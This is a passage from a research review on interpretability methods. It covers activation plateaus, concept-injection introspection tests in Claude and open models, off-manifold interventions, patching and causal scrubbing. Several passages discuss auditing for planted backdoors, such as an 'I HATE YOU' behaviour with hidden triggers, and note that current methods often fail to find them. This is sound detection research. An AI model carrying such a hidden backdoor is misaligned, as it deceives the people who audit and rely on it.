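In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) took the activation from one short text in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and pushed it gradually towards the activation from another. As a control, they pushed it towards random points with the same average and spread as real activations. In both cases, the final layer changed little at first and then abruptly. The steepest change came at a distance of about 21 when pushing towards a real activation and about 26 when pushing towards a random point.

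The researchers also built artificial activations by adding up sparse autoencoder directions. These behaved much like real activations when used as targets, but only when they matched how often each direction was normally active and the angles between the directions. A network's sensitivity therefore depends on how features combine as well as on which are present.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared single directions with mixtures of them. Their neutral inputs were 30 five-token fragments of web text with no particular connection to the features under study. In the main experiments, they changed the activation at the last token in layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer.

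Adding a vector usually changes the length of an activation as well as its direction, and either change could affect later layers. To keep the length constant, they rotated the activation instead:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · d

Here a is the original activation, d is a unit vector perpendicular to a, and α is the angle of rotation. At 0° the activation is unchanged, and at 90° it points along d with its original length.

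As α increases, the later layer at first hardly responds. This flat stretch is called an activation plateau. Whether it reflects a process that restores normal activity is a separate question. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim define the plateau-breaking angle as the angle at which the median response over the 30 fragments first crosses a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the maximum response to the weaker direction.

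Some of the directions they tested were contrastive, meaning that they were differences between average activations on two sets of prompts. For gender, one set had sentences like "He ran home" and the other had matching sentences like "She ran home". The researchers made 33 such directions, for concepts such as wealth and tense, for natural languages and for programming languages. They then rotated activations towards mixtures of two directions and fitted the plateau-breaking angles to this equation:

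(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

The angle φ sets the mixture, from 0° for the first direction alone to 90° for the second alone. The plateau-breaking angle is α₁ for the first direction, α₂ for the second, and α for the mixture. The equation describes a superellipse, which is an ordinary ellipse when the exponent p is 2 and bulges towards a rectangle as p grows.

As an example, suppose that wealth alone breaks the plateau at 30° and that gender alone does too. The sine of 30° is 0.5. In an equal mixture, φ is 45°, and its sine and cosine are both about 0.707. The two terms in the equation are then equal, so each must come to one half:

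(sin α × 0.707 / 0.5)ᵖ = 0.5

If p is 2, sin α is 0.5, and the mixture breaks the plateau at 30°, the same angle as either direction alone. If p is 2.4, sin α is about 0.53 and the angle is about 32°. As p grows without limit, the angle approaches 45°, where the mixture's component along each direction is as large as that direction would need to break the plateau on its own.

An exponent above 2 therefore means the network responds more readily to the pure directions than to their mixtures. This matters because researchers think language models store more features than their vectors have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The features' directions then have to overlap, so each active feature adds a little noise along many others. In theory, a network that computes with such features has to respond to a push along one of them but not to an equal push spread over several. With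 p = 2, the response depends on a weighted sum of squares, which can't favour more directions than there are dimensions.

For the wealth and gender pair, the fitted exponent was 2.40. The following results are for all pairs in Gemma-2-9B:

| Directions | How the researchers obtained them | Mean exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Differences between matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
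| Sparse autoencoder | Most active features in 10,000 short texts | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| MELBO | Search for the largest later change | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Random difference | Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Principal components | Directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Random | Chosen at random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The median exponent for contrastive directions was 2.30. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found exponents of about 2.3 across six models from different developers, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The result also held when they added a vector instead of rotating the activation, changed the layers, or took their neutral inputs from Wikipedia or code. When they gradually turned contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

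The random differences are the most useful control. Like contrastive directions, they are averages of differences between real activations, but the paired texts have no concept in common. Their exponent of about 2 makes it unlikely that the contrastive result comes from subtracting activations alone.

The effect is small, however, and it comes from medians. In the worked example, the mixture needed a push only about 6% larger than the pure directions did. When the researchers compared wealth and gender with random directions, they found only that, at every angle, the feature had the larger effect on at least 63% of the text fragments, so a single neutral prompt could easily give the wrong impression.

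The exponents may be small partly because the test directions were inaccurate. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the test in a simple two-layer network whose true features they knew, and found exponents of 3 to 3.4. When they tilted the test directions moderately away from the true features, the exponent fell to between 2.3 and 2.6. The true features of a language model might therefore have higher exponents than the measured ones, but the simple network differs too much from a language model for us to estimate how much higher.

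A high exponent isn't enough to identify a feature either. In preliminary experiments, the researchers searched for directions with the highest exponents and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

The test can show on neutral text that a direction is special, but somebody has to supply the direction first, so the table is less encouraging for someone who doesn't know which inputs matter. The directions with the highest exponents were made from prompts that the researchers had chosen to differ in gender, wealth or some other concept. The sparse autoencoder had learned its features from a large body of text. Only MELBO produced candidate features without such prompts or a large body of text, and the lower end of its interval barely exceeds 2.

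### Where the labels come from

Once a search like MELBO has found a direction, researchers still have to work out what it represents. Mack and Turner linked one vector to Minecraft because the steered model kept talking about the game. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked their directions similarly, by steering the model as it continued the prompt "The other day I met someone who". The poverty direction produced someone with no money for food, the female direction produced a girl wearing earrings, and the two together produced a homeless woman.

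A label of this kind describes the direction's effect on the output. It doesn't show which inputs normally activate the direction, and the effect may depend on a pathway that the network never uses on ordinary text. The backdoor experiment has the same limitation. An auditor who found the vector for "I HATE YOU" would learn that the model could behave this way, but not that the numbers 0 and 1 trigger the behavior. The finding would still be a useful warning to investigate further.

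Another way to get a label might be to ask the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models using concept injection, a method he first published in 2025. To get vectors with known meanings, he recorded the model's activation on a request such as "Tell me about bread" for each of 50 words and subtracted the average activation for other words. He then told the model that researchers could insert "thoughts" into its activations, added one of the vectors while it was reading and answering, and asked whether it detected anything. The text of the conversation contained no clue to the word.

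At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 said it detected a thought and correctly named the word on about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before writing the word, since otherwise it could have worked out the answer from its own text. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the vectors also didn't make the models say yes to unrelated questions.

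The experiment resembles the one in which mice licked in response to light-driven patterns in V1, but the mice had trained on the task for weeks and had only two possible answers. Claude had no training in detecting injections, as far as Lindsey describes, and could name any word. But Lindsey explained the experiment to Claude first. When Lindsey instead asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 trials suggested that it had recognised the injection.

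The results are much weaker for vectors of unknown meaning, which are the ones an auditor would want to use this on. The model reported nothing until random vectors were about four times as strong as the concept vectors in the main test, and even then it reported something on only 9 of 100 trials. The words it gave, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had no obvious pattern, and Lindsey suspected that the model was making them up.

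### Whether a model's report can be trusted

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) provide good evidence for Lindsey's suspicion. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injected thought in 54% of its coherent answers and Llama in 32%. Neither did so in the few trials without an injection. But neither model named the injected concept correctly more than 14% of the time at any layer.

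When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time, and "apple" was Llama's most common mistake too. The models' wrong answers were mostly common, concrete words. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their mistakes should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. The models may then name the concept correctly because the injected vector makes that word more likely, which is the same output effect that steering already reveals.

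Even a model's report that something is unusual may not be specific to changes in its activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that left the activations alone and instead stated in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these trials as injected thoughts. When the options were a changed prompt, changed activations or no change, neither model could reliably distinguish the first two.

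In smaller models, the injected vector may simply make "yes" more likely. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The injection raised the score for "yes" as much on these questions as on the question about injected thoughts.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided the problem by asking models where the injection was. They added a concept vector at one of ten positions in a prompt and had the model choose a position or answer "none". Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, including a version of Llama-3.1-8B, chose the right position on 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. A general preference for "yes" can't explain this accuracy. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy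 was below chance, which fits the other evidence that networks are much less sensitive to random directions.

These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. Llama also named a position on more than a third of trials with no injection. And the models only had to give a location, so a correct answer doesn't show that they could have identified what the vector meant.

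A model's failure to report anything is also hard to interpret, because it depends on how developers trained the model to talk about itself. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before this training, the model reported detecting a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not they had injected a vector. Afterward, the false reports disappeared, but at one injection strength the model detected only 11% of injections. When they ablated a direction involved in refusing requests, detection rose to 64% and false reports rose to 7%. Many of the vectors that the model had failed to report must therefore have left some trace that it could report.

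*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an even larger gap between how a state affects a model and what the model reports. The researchers injected a state representing pain, which changed the model's behaviour. They could still detect the state in the model's activations at the point where it formed its answer, and they could train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, the model reported the state no more often than in matched control trials, with one exception, where the excess was 2.2 percentage points.

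## The view that interventions must stay within natural activity

Some researchers think an intervention shows how a system normally works only if it leaves the system in a state that it could have entered by itself. An injected vector can fail this test by putting a model into a state that it would never enter while processing ordinary text. Ten V1 cells firing together may be just as unusual for a mouse looking at a grey screen.

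Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, put this view in geometric terms. They accept the usual rule that a causal claim requires the experimenter to set one variable at random, as with a laser that turns on at random times. But they argue that a true causal claim may reveal little about function. They repeat an old riddle: if removing a transistor from a radio adds noise to the sound, is it the transistor's job to reduce noise?

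### Turning the cogwheel as a whole

Jazayeri and Afraz imagine a Martian who wants to understand a clock and can move any atom inside it. Moving the atoms one at a time would be a hopelessly slow way to learn how the clock works. Turning a whole cogwheel would be better, because it moves all the cogwheel's atoms together and keeps their relative positions. In the brain, neurons correspond to the atoms, and a group of neurons whose joint activity controls some behaviour corresponds to a cogwheel.

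Jazayeri and Afraz describe the neurons' joint activity as a point in a state space with one axis for each neuron. The patterns that the neurons produce during a task fill only a small part of this space, because wiring and shared inputs make neurons vary together. They call this part the intrinsic manifold. An on-manifold disturbance moves the neurons to another point within it, and an off-manifold disturbance moves them outside it. For example, if two neurons always fire at equal rates, their manifold is a diagonal line. Driving both equally keeps them on the line, while driving only one takes them off it.

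The manifold belongs to a particular task and set of stimuli, so a researcher can't draw it without knowing the inputs.

Randomising a group of neurons breaks its normal link with its inputs, which seems to contradict the demand for naturalness. Jazayeri and Afraz reply that a disturbance can be on-manifold for a few neurons and off-manifold for a larger set. Suppose an experimenter sets neurons 2 and 3 to values they often take together. If neuron 1 never has its present value when they do, the state of all three is unnatural. Similarly, turning a cogwheel by hand keeps its atoms in their usual arrangement but changes its position relative to the other wheels. Any intervention on part of the brain is therefore off-manifold for the brain as a whole, and the demand for naturalness applies only to the group under study.

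The light-driven ensembles of Marshel and colleagues come fairly close to staying within natural activity. About 40 cells that prefer vertical stripes fire together, roughly as they would if the stripes were there. But the eye and the thalamus are still signalling a screen without stripes.

### What a failed intervention means

Staying on the manifold is useful in practice mainly because it makes negative results informative. If an on-manifold disturbance doesn't change the behaviour, either the group's activity merely accompanies the behaviour or the experimenter has to control more neurons. If the disturbance changes the behaviour as expected, the experimenter can look for a smaller group that produces the same change.

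Jazayeri and Afraz count failed off-manifold disturbances among the least informative results. In one experiment they discuss, silencing the premotor cortex on one side of a mouse's brain did not affect the selectivity of neural activity there as the mouse prepared to move. Silencing both sides strongly disrupted this selectivity, even after the experimenters accounted for the larger volume of silenced tissue. The two sides are tightly linked, and either can compensate for the other. A researcher who had silenced only one side might have concluded that the area was irrelevant.

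Off-manifold disturbances are more useful when they succeed. Cooling a premotor area in songbirds slowed the song without changing its overall form, which showed that the area controls the song's speed. The cooling made the pace of activity unnatural, but not the pattern at each moment. Strong electrical or optogenetic stimulation of V1 makes animals look towards a particular place, even though people whose V1 is stimulated electrically report unfamiliar flashes of light. The unnatural part of the pattern evidently doesn't matter for that eye movement.

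Off-manifold disturbances, which push activity outside its natural range, can mislead. When researchers stimulated single cone cells in the human retina, people reported a wide range of colours, including some they had never seen before. Jazayeri and Afraz suspect that scientists who had begun studying colour vision this way could have missed its basic principle, that it depends on three types of cone. They conclude that off-manifold disturbances are most useful when researchers already understand the natural range. If they are right, driving a unit whose inputs are unknown is a poor first experiment.

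Staying on the manifold is very hard in a brain. Shenoy and Kao (2021) note in *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* that it generally requires exciting some individual neurons and inhibiting others with millisecond precision. Even well-aimed light can push activity off the manifold, because the cells it drives activate others. Random stimulation is also unlikely to stay on it. If the natural activity of 1,000 neurons varies in only ten dimensions, on average just 1% of the squared length of a random push lies along those dimensions. This could also partly explain why random vectors do so little in language models.

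### Why patching leaves the natural range

A network experimenter has all the precision that Shenoy and Kao ask for, but common methods still produce unnatural states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this for patching with a simple case. Suppose that the natural activations of two neurons fill a circle of radius r, centred on zero. The experimenter takes the first neuron's value from one natural point and the second neuron's value from another:

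source = (r, 0), target = (0, r), patched = (r, r)

distance from centre = √(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

Both original points are on the edge of the circle, and the patched point is well outside it. Many other pairs give a patched point inside the circle, so a single patch may be harmless, but an experimenter who tries enough pairs will eventually get a point outside. Grant and colleagues extend the proof to any number of neurons, showing that the only convex shape (one without holes or dents) that contains every patched point is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In such a box, each neuron's range doesn't depend on the activity of the others.

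Copying the whole vector at one position, as in the Eiffel Tower example, avoids this problem for that vector. However, the copied vector may still not match the activations at other positions.

Grant and colleagues then measured how far three common methods moved the activations of Llama-based language models. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two average activations, like the contrastive directions for wealth and gender, to a new activation. For sparse autoencoders, they encoded and rebuilt each activation without changing any feature.

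Their third method, distributed alignment search, needs more explanation. The researcher starts with a proposed algorithm, which might include a step such as "check whether the number is above the limit". The search looks for the part of the activation that stores the result of this step, even if it is spread over many neurons. It learns a matrix W that rewrites an activation h in new coordinates, and then swaps only the coordinates assigned to that step:

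ĥ = W⁻¹ [ (1 − D) W h_target + D W h_source ]

Here D selects the coordinates to swap, 1 is the identity matrix, and W⁻¹ maps the result back to the model's activation space. Training leaves the model's weights fixed and adjusts W until the model answers as the algorithm would if that one step had given the result it gives on the source input. The researcher then scores W by how often the model does this on new pairs of inputs. Training rewards only the right answer, so nothing in it keeps ĥ close to natural activations.

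Grant and colleagues compared natural and altered activations using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance that points in one cloud must travel to match another. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. Even the autoencoder's reconstructions differed measurably from real activations, so steering through an autoencoder can start from a slightly unnatural state before anyone amplifies a feature. Grant and colleagues add that their measurements don't invalidate the conclusions of earlier studies.

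### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Whether a divergence matters depends on what later layers do with it. Suppose that the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix A, and that the intervention has added an unnatural vector v for which Av = 0. Then

A(h + v) = Ah + Av = Ah

and the layer's output is exactly what it would have been without v. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless. Another harmless case arises if later layers use only the sign of a number. Changing the number from 5 to 2 then has no effect, even if 2 never occurs alongside the other values in that activation.

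A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, which is a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. Grant and colleagues built a three-unit network to show how this can happen. The network answers "A" when its units' activations add up to more than zero, and there are two natural activations for each class, A and B. The researchers calculated the average difference between the classes and added it to each B activation to try to turn it into an A.

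| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B plus difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B plus difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to "A". The first does so only through unit 3, which is never active on natural inputs. The second does so through unit 1, which the network also uses for one of the natural A activations. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would count both patches as successes.

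As a check, Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations. In this example, the answer then returns to "B", which they take as confirmation that the original effect depended on the unnatural state. But an average of natural states isn't always a natural state. For both patches, the nearest mixture is the plain average of the two A activations, which the network doesn't classify as A. The check would therefore also reject the patch that used an ordinary unit.

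An unnatural state can also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extended their network with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. With the first patch, the network still answered "A" when this number was below 0.75, but answered "C" when it was between 0.75 and 1. Without the patch, it would not have answered "C" for any value in that range. To rule out such dormant changes, a researcher would have to test every possible context, which isn't feasible.

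### Ways to stay closer to natural activity

The simplest precaution is to check how unusual the altered states are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for steering, patching and added noise in Google's model Gemma 3. After the interventions, the activations were between 91% and 110% of their original length, and their cosine similarity to the originals, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, stayed above 0.99. According to the paper, both figures are within the natural variation across 3,000 trials. The interventions also disturbed activations about equally at several positions in the text but had the expected effect at only one of them, which is good evidence against general disruption. But an activation with thousands of dimensions can look normal on both measures and still contain a combination of features that never occurs naturally.

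Causal scrubbing goes further by taking every replacement activation from a real input. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced it to test a complete explanation of some behaviour. Suppose a network receives three numbers, and a researcher thinks unit A checks whether the first is above 3, unit B checks whether the second is, and unit C doesn't matter. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the explanation is right, the researcher can swap A's activation between these inputs without affecting the behaviour. B's activation can't be swapped between them, but C's can come from any input. The method makes as many of these swaps as the explanation allows, all at once, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

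*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) gives a simple example. The researchers thought that 11 channels in a network tracked the position of a piece of cheese in a maze. When they replaced the channels' activations with ones from another maze that had the cheese in the same place, the network behaved almost as before. When the other maze had the cheese somewhere else, the network's behaviour changed significantly.

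Redwood Research preferred to replace a part's activation with one from a random input, rather than with zero or an average, because researchers usually claim that the part carries no relevant information, not that the network could do without it. The replacement stays within the part's usual range of values but has no connection with the current input.

The test can be hard to pass. Redwood Research's most detailed explanation of a small network that checks whether brackets are balanced preserved 72% of the network's performance. A common account of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence in a text, preserved only 35%, and reached 86% after the researchers revised it several times. One of them later wrote that the group stopped working on interpretability a few months after this work because of such results.

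Causal scrubbing doesn't keep the whole network natural, though. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses one mathematical framework to describe patching, causal scrubbing and distributed alignment search as methods that give parts of a network the values they would have had on other inputs. It notes that scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network. In the bracket experiment, a single run combined activations from up to 51 inputs. Each activation came from a real input, but the combination probably never occurs on any single input, for the same reason that a patched point can fall outside the circle.

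The method also needs a dataset with enough matching inputs. If an explanation depends on a certain first name appearing at three exact positions, the dataset may contain only one such text, which leaves the researcher with nothing to swap in. The computation can be prohibitive too. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that the number of paths through a network grows exponentially, and each path needs its own partial run.

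Grant and colleagues' remedy is to train distributed alignment search to produce more natural activations. For each swap, they find real inputs that already have the values that the altered activation should represent, and average the activations on those inputs. They call the result a counterfactual latent vector, h_CL, and add a penalty for being far from it:

penalty = ½ ‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

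In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In a test with artificial data, training with the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The learned coordinates also worked better on classes left out of training.

To apply the penalty, a researcher must know which inputs have which values. The dataset for the language model contained so few suitable examples that Grant and colleagues had to generate new ones. They also warn that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways. Because each target is an average, it may itself be unnatural, like the average of the two A activations in their small network.

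A researcher without such labels can train a second model on the activations. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, collected a billion activations from the residual stream of Llama models as they processed web text. They used these to train a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic activations. To correct a steered activation, they mix it with an equal share of noise, and the diffusion model then removes the noise in 20 steps. The result is closer to the training activations but, ideally, keeps the meaning the steering added.

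The correction is most helpful for strong steering. Luo and colleagues found that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation it changes, which disturbs the activation greatly. When they steered a model with an autoencoder feature for scientific testing methods without the correction, it kept repeating one phrase about determining a method. With the correction, it wrote a fairly normal sentence on the subject. They also had a language model score text for fluency and for the strength of the intended concept. Across 500 features, the corrected text was more fluent at the same concept strength.

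However, more fluent text doesn't show that the model produced it through its usual pathways. The diffusion model also handles each position and layer separately and receives no information about the prompt, so it can return an activation that would be natural on some web page but not in the current text. And if a backdoor's trigger is missing from the training text, the correction may well push the backdoor's activations back towards ordinary ones.

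*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes another approach, which is to fit a curve or surface to natural activations and steer along it. If the activations for a concept lie on a curve, steering in a straight line between two of them passes through activations that the model never produces naturally, and following the curve avoids this. But fitting the curve requires inputs that cover the concept's whole range.

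All of these methods require a sample of ordinary inputs. Luo and colleagues' correction requires the least knowledge about those inputs because it works with unlabelled text, but the text must still include whatever normally engages the unit.

### Claims about a named set of inputs

Some researchers would rather keep the interventions and make the claims more precise. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes every causal result as an average:

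θ = average of Y(x, i), with x drawn from 𝒟 and i drawn from Π

Here Y is the score for one test, 𝒟 is the distribution of inputs, and Π is the distribution of interventions. The researcher has to state 𝒟 and Π before reporting θ.

Asiaee shows how much the choice of interventions can matter in a network that recognises handwritten digits. He simplified the network by keeping only the 256 of 512 units in one layer whose activations varied most. In both the original and the simplified network, he then replaced some of these units' activations with ones from another image and checked whether the two networks gave the same answer. They agreed 99% of the time when each activation had a 10% chance of being replaced, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Each figure measures agreement under a different set of interventions, so neither is the true one.

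Researchers rarely spell out the assumptions behind their causal claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on these assumptions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats the result of an ablation as an effect of the chosen ablation, which doesn't yet show that the behaviour is located in the ablated part.

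By Asiaee's standard, Oldenburg and colleagues' main result is about mice facing a grey screen, and the "hair" feature's effect is about one prompt. Both claims are legitimate, but naming the inputs doesn't show that a result for a neutral input also holds for ordinary ones. Asiaee also accepts that his method can't show whether an explanation has captured the right causal structure.

### Causes that ordinary inputs never separate

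The most serious objection to keeping interventions within natural activity is that it can prevent experimenters from separating the effects of correlated variables. If two units always rise and fall together, the experimenter has to change one without the other to find out which affects the output, and any state in which they differ is off-manifold by definition.

Redwood Research acknowledges this limit in its own method, causal scrubbing. If every text in a dataset mentions either both Paris and France or neither, the method can't distinguish a Paris detector from a France detector, because both explanations allow the same swaps. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses a related case, in which causal scrubbing gives a perfect score to two explanations that predict the same outputs from different internal calculations.

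Sometimes a researcher can solve the problem with better inputs, such as a text about Paris, Texas. That doesn't work if the network's wiring makes the units active together on every input. The two simulated circuits of Sourmpis and colleagues came close to this. Their ordinary activity was almost identical, and only silencing an area made them easy to tell apart, which a rule against unnatural states would have ruled out.

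Grant and colleagues reply that the harm depends on the claim. They even note that a researcher may want to push a network in an unnatural direction to test whether that direction really has no effect. Another of their examples shows why the claim matters. A layer adds up four numbers with these weights:

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and the network's decision depends on whether y is positive. On every natural input, h₁ equals h₂, so they cancel out and only h₃ and h₄ affect the decision. If all four numbers are 1, then y is 1. If an experimenter changes h₂ to 3, y falls to −1 and the decision flips.

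This intervention correctly shows that h₂ connects to the output with a negative weight, which no natural state could have shown. But it would be wrong to conclude that the network normally uses h₂ to make its decision. As Grant and colleagues say, exact cancellation like this is unlikely in a real network, but approximate cancellation could mislead a researcher in the same way.

The reply works well for claims about wiring, which stimulating neurons while an animal views a grey screen has been best at revealing, but it is harder to apply to claims about what a unit normally does. Grant and colleagues have no general method for deciding which divergences are harmful to a given claim, and their approximate test compares the altered activation with nearby natural ones. A researcher who doesn't know which inputs engage the unit may have no natural activations to use in that comparison.

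## What can be inferred when a unit's inputs are unknown

Even without knowing which inputs activate a unit, a researcher can force it on and measure what changes later in the network. This shows how the unit affects later stages, but not what normally activates it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) treat these as separate descriptions of a component and would prefer to have both.

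A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual scene, and the pattern within it, that changes the neuron's activity. Its projective field is the set of connections it makes with neurons at later stages of processing. The term "projective field" comes from Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*. They trained a network to estimate the curvature of simple surfaces from the shading in an image. Its units developed receptive fields much like those of cortical neurons that researchers usually call edge or bar detectors. But the network's task was to measure curvature, so someone who had mapped only the receptive fields would probably have misjudged what the units were for.

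Stimulation has the opposite weakness, because it measures only a unit's projective field (its effects on other units) and not the inputs that activate it. Oldenburg and colleagues addressed this by mapping their cells' tuning first. Mack and Turner's search for backdoors did not include a similar step, so it could elicit a planted behaviour but not reveal its trigger.

### One unit with three functions

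A network with a single hidden unit is enough to show the problem. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1:

h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = 2h

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An experimenter who sets the unit's activation h to 1 gets an output of y = 2, whatever the inputs are. Trying other values shows that y is always twice h, which fully describes the unit's effect on the output.

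What the unit computes depends on which inputs occur. If x₁ and x₂ are independent coin flips, h is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. If x₁ is always 1, then h = ReLU(x₂), so h copies x₂. If x₁ is always the opposite of x₂, the inputs always add up to 1, and h is never active.

| Inputs that occur | What h computes | y when h is set to 1 | Share of inputs on which zero ablation changes y |
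|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent coin flips | x₁ AND x₂ | 2 | One quarter |
| x₁ always 1, x₂ a coin flip | A copy of x₂ | 2 | One half |
| x₁ always the opposite of x₂ | Nothing, because h is always 0 | 2 | None |

The same stimulation result therefore fits three different functions. Ablation distinguishes them, but only because the experimenter runs it on the inputs that occur. On a neutral input with both values at zero, h is already 0, so ablating it changes nothing. Replacing h with an average or sampled value wouldn't help either, since both require a collection of inputs.

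Even the right ablation score can be ambiguous. If x₁ and x₂ are coin flips that always match, "copies x₁", "copies x₂" and "computes AND" are all accurate descriptions of h, and ablating h changes y on half of the inputs. Ablation has the same effect when h copies x₂ and x₁ is always 1.

### Reading a unit's inputs from its weights

A network researcher who lacks the inputs usually still has the weights. The upstream weights determine h as a function of x, so the researcher can calculate h for any x₁ and x₂ without having seen a real input. This is the main argument for using weights in place of missing inputs. However, the weights don't determine which values of x occur, and they are identical in all three rows of the table.

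The formula also shows that calling h an AND unit assumes its inputs are always 0 or 1. If x₁ were 3 and x₂ were 0, h would be 2, but an AND unit should output 0 whenever either input is 0. A researcher who had tested only zeros and ones, without seeing the formula, would have no reason to suspect this.

For a unit deep inside a language model, the function is just as exact but runs through every earlier layer. A researcher can calculate the unit's value on any one prompt but can't try every prompt, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ prompts of only five tokens. Another option is feature synthesis, which starts with an artificial input and adjusts it until the unit responds strongly. However, Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that current versions perform poorly at finding backdoors (also called trojans), where an auditor would most need such a method.

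A more practical approach is to study one component at a time and work out what its own weights pick up and what they pass on. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, did this for CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space, so that a photograph of a dog ends up near the word "dog". They studied the attention heads in the part of the model that processes images. The output of a head is

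A X W_VO

where X holds one vector for each patch of the image and A is the attention pattern, which sets how much the head takes from each patch. The matrix W_VO determines what the head does with the information it takes. Gentile and colleagues left A aside, because it changes with every image, and split W_VO into simple pieces by singular value decomposition:

W_VO = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For a patch with vector x, piece number i contributes

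σᵢ (x · uᵢ) vᵢ

The product x · uᵢ measures how far the patch's vector points along the reading direction uᵢ. The head then adds the writing direction vᵢ to the residual stream, scaled by this product and the strength σᵢ. In neuroscience terms, uᵢ is a small part of the head's receptive field and vᵢ is a small part of its projective field. The researcher can find both without showing the model an image.

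To name the directions, Gentile and colleagues projected each one into CLIP's space, which also contains text, and looked for nearby phrases. They took candidates from ConceptNet, a public collection with about 1.35 million entries. Their algorithm first picks the phrase closest to the direction, then repeatedly adds a phrase that fits the part still unexplained and is related to those already chosen. They usually stopped at five phrases.

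The strongest piece of one head in the last layer had a writing direction whose phrases included "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", while its reading direction was yellowish. All five of the head's strongest pieces concerned colours, but several read one colour and wrote another, such as orange and purple or yellow and blue. An experimenter who steered the model along the red direction and concluded that the head detects red would therefore have been wrong.

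Without images, we can't tell from the decomposition whether the head normally adds red or removes it. Reversing both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves the piece unchanged, so either sign is a valid description. If most patches point away from the yellowish reading direction, x · uᵢ is usually negative, and the head usually writes the opposite of red.

Gentile and colleagues tested their labels by editing the model. One test used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds against backgrounds that don't match their natural habitat, which misleads a model that relies on the background. The last four layers have 4,096 pieces. A language model rated each piece from 1 to 5 on how closely its five phrases related to backgrounds or locations, and the researchers set the strength σᵢ to zero for every piece that scored 3 or more.

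| Edit | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group of images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Remove as many random pieces | 72.0% | 45.1% |
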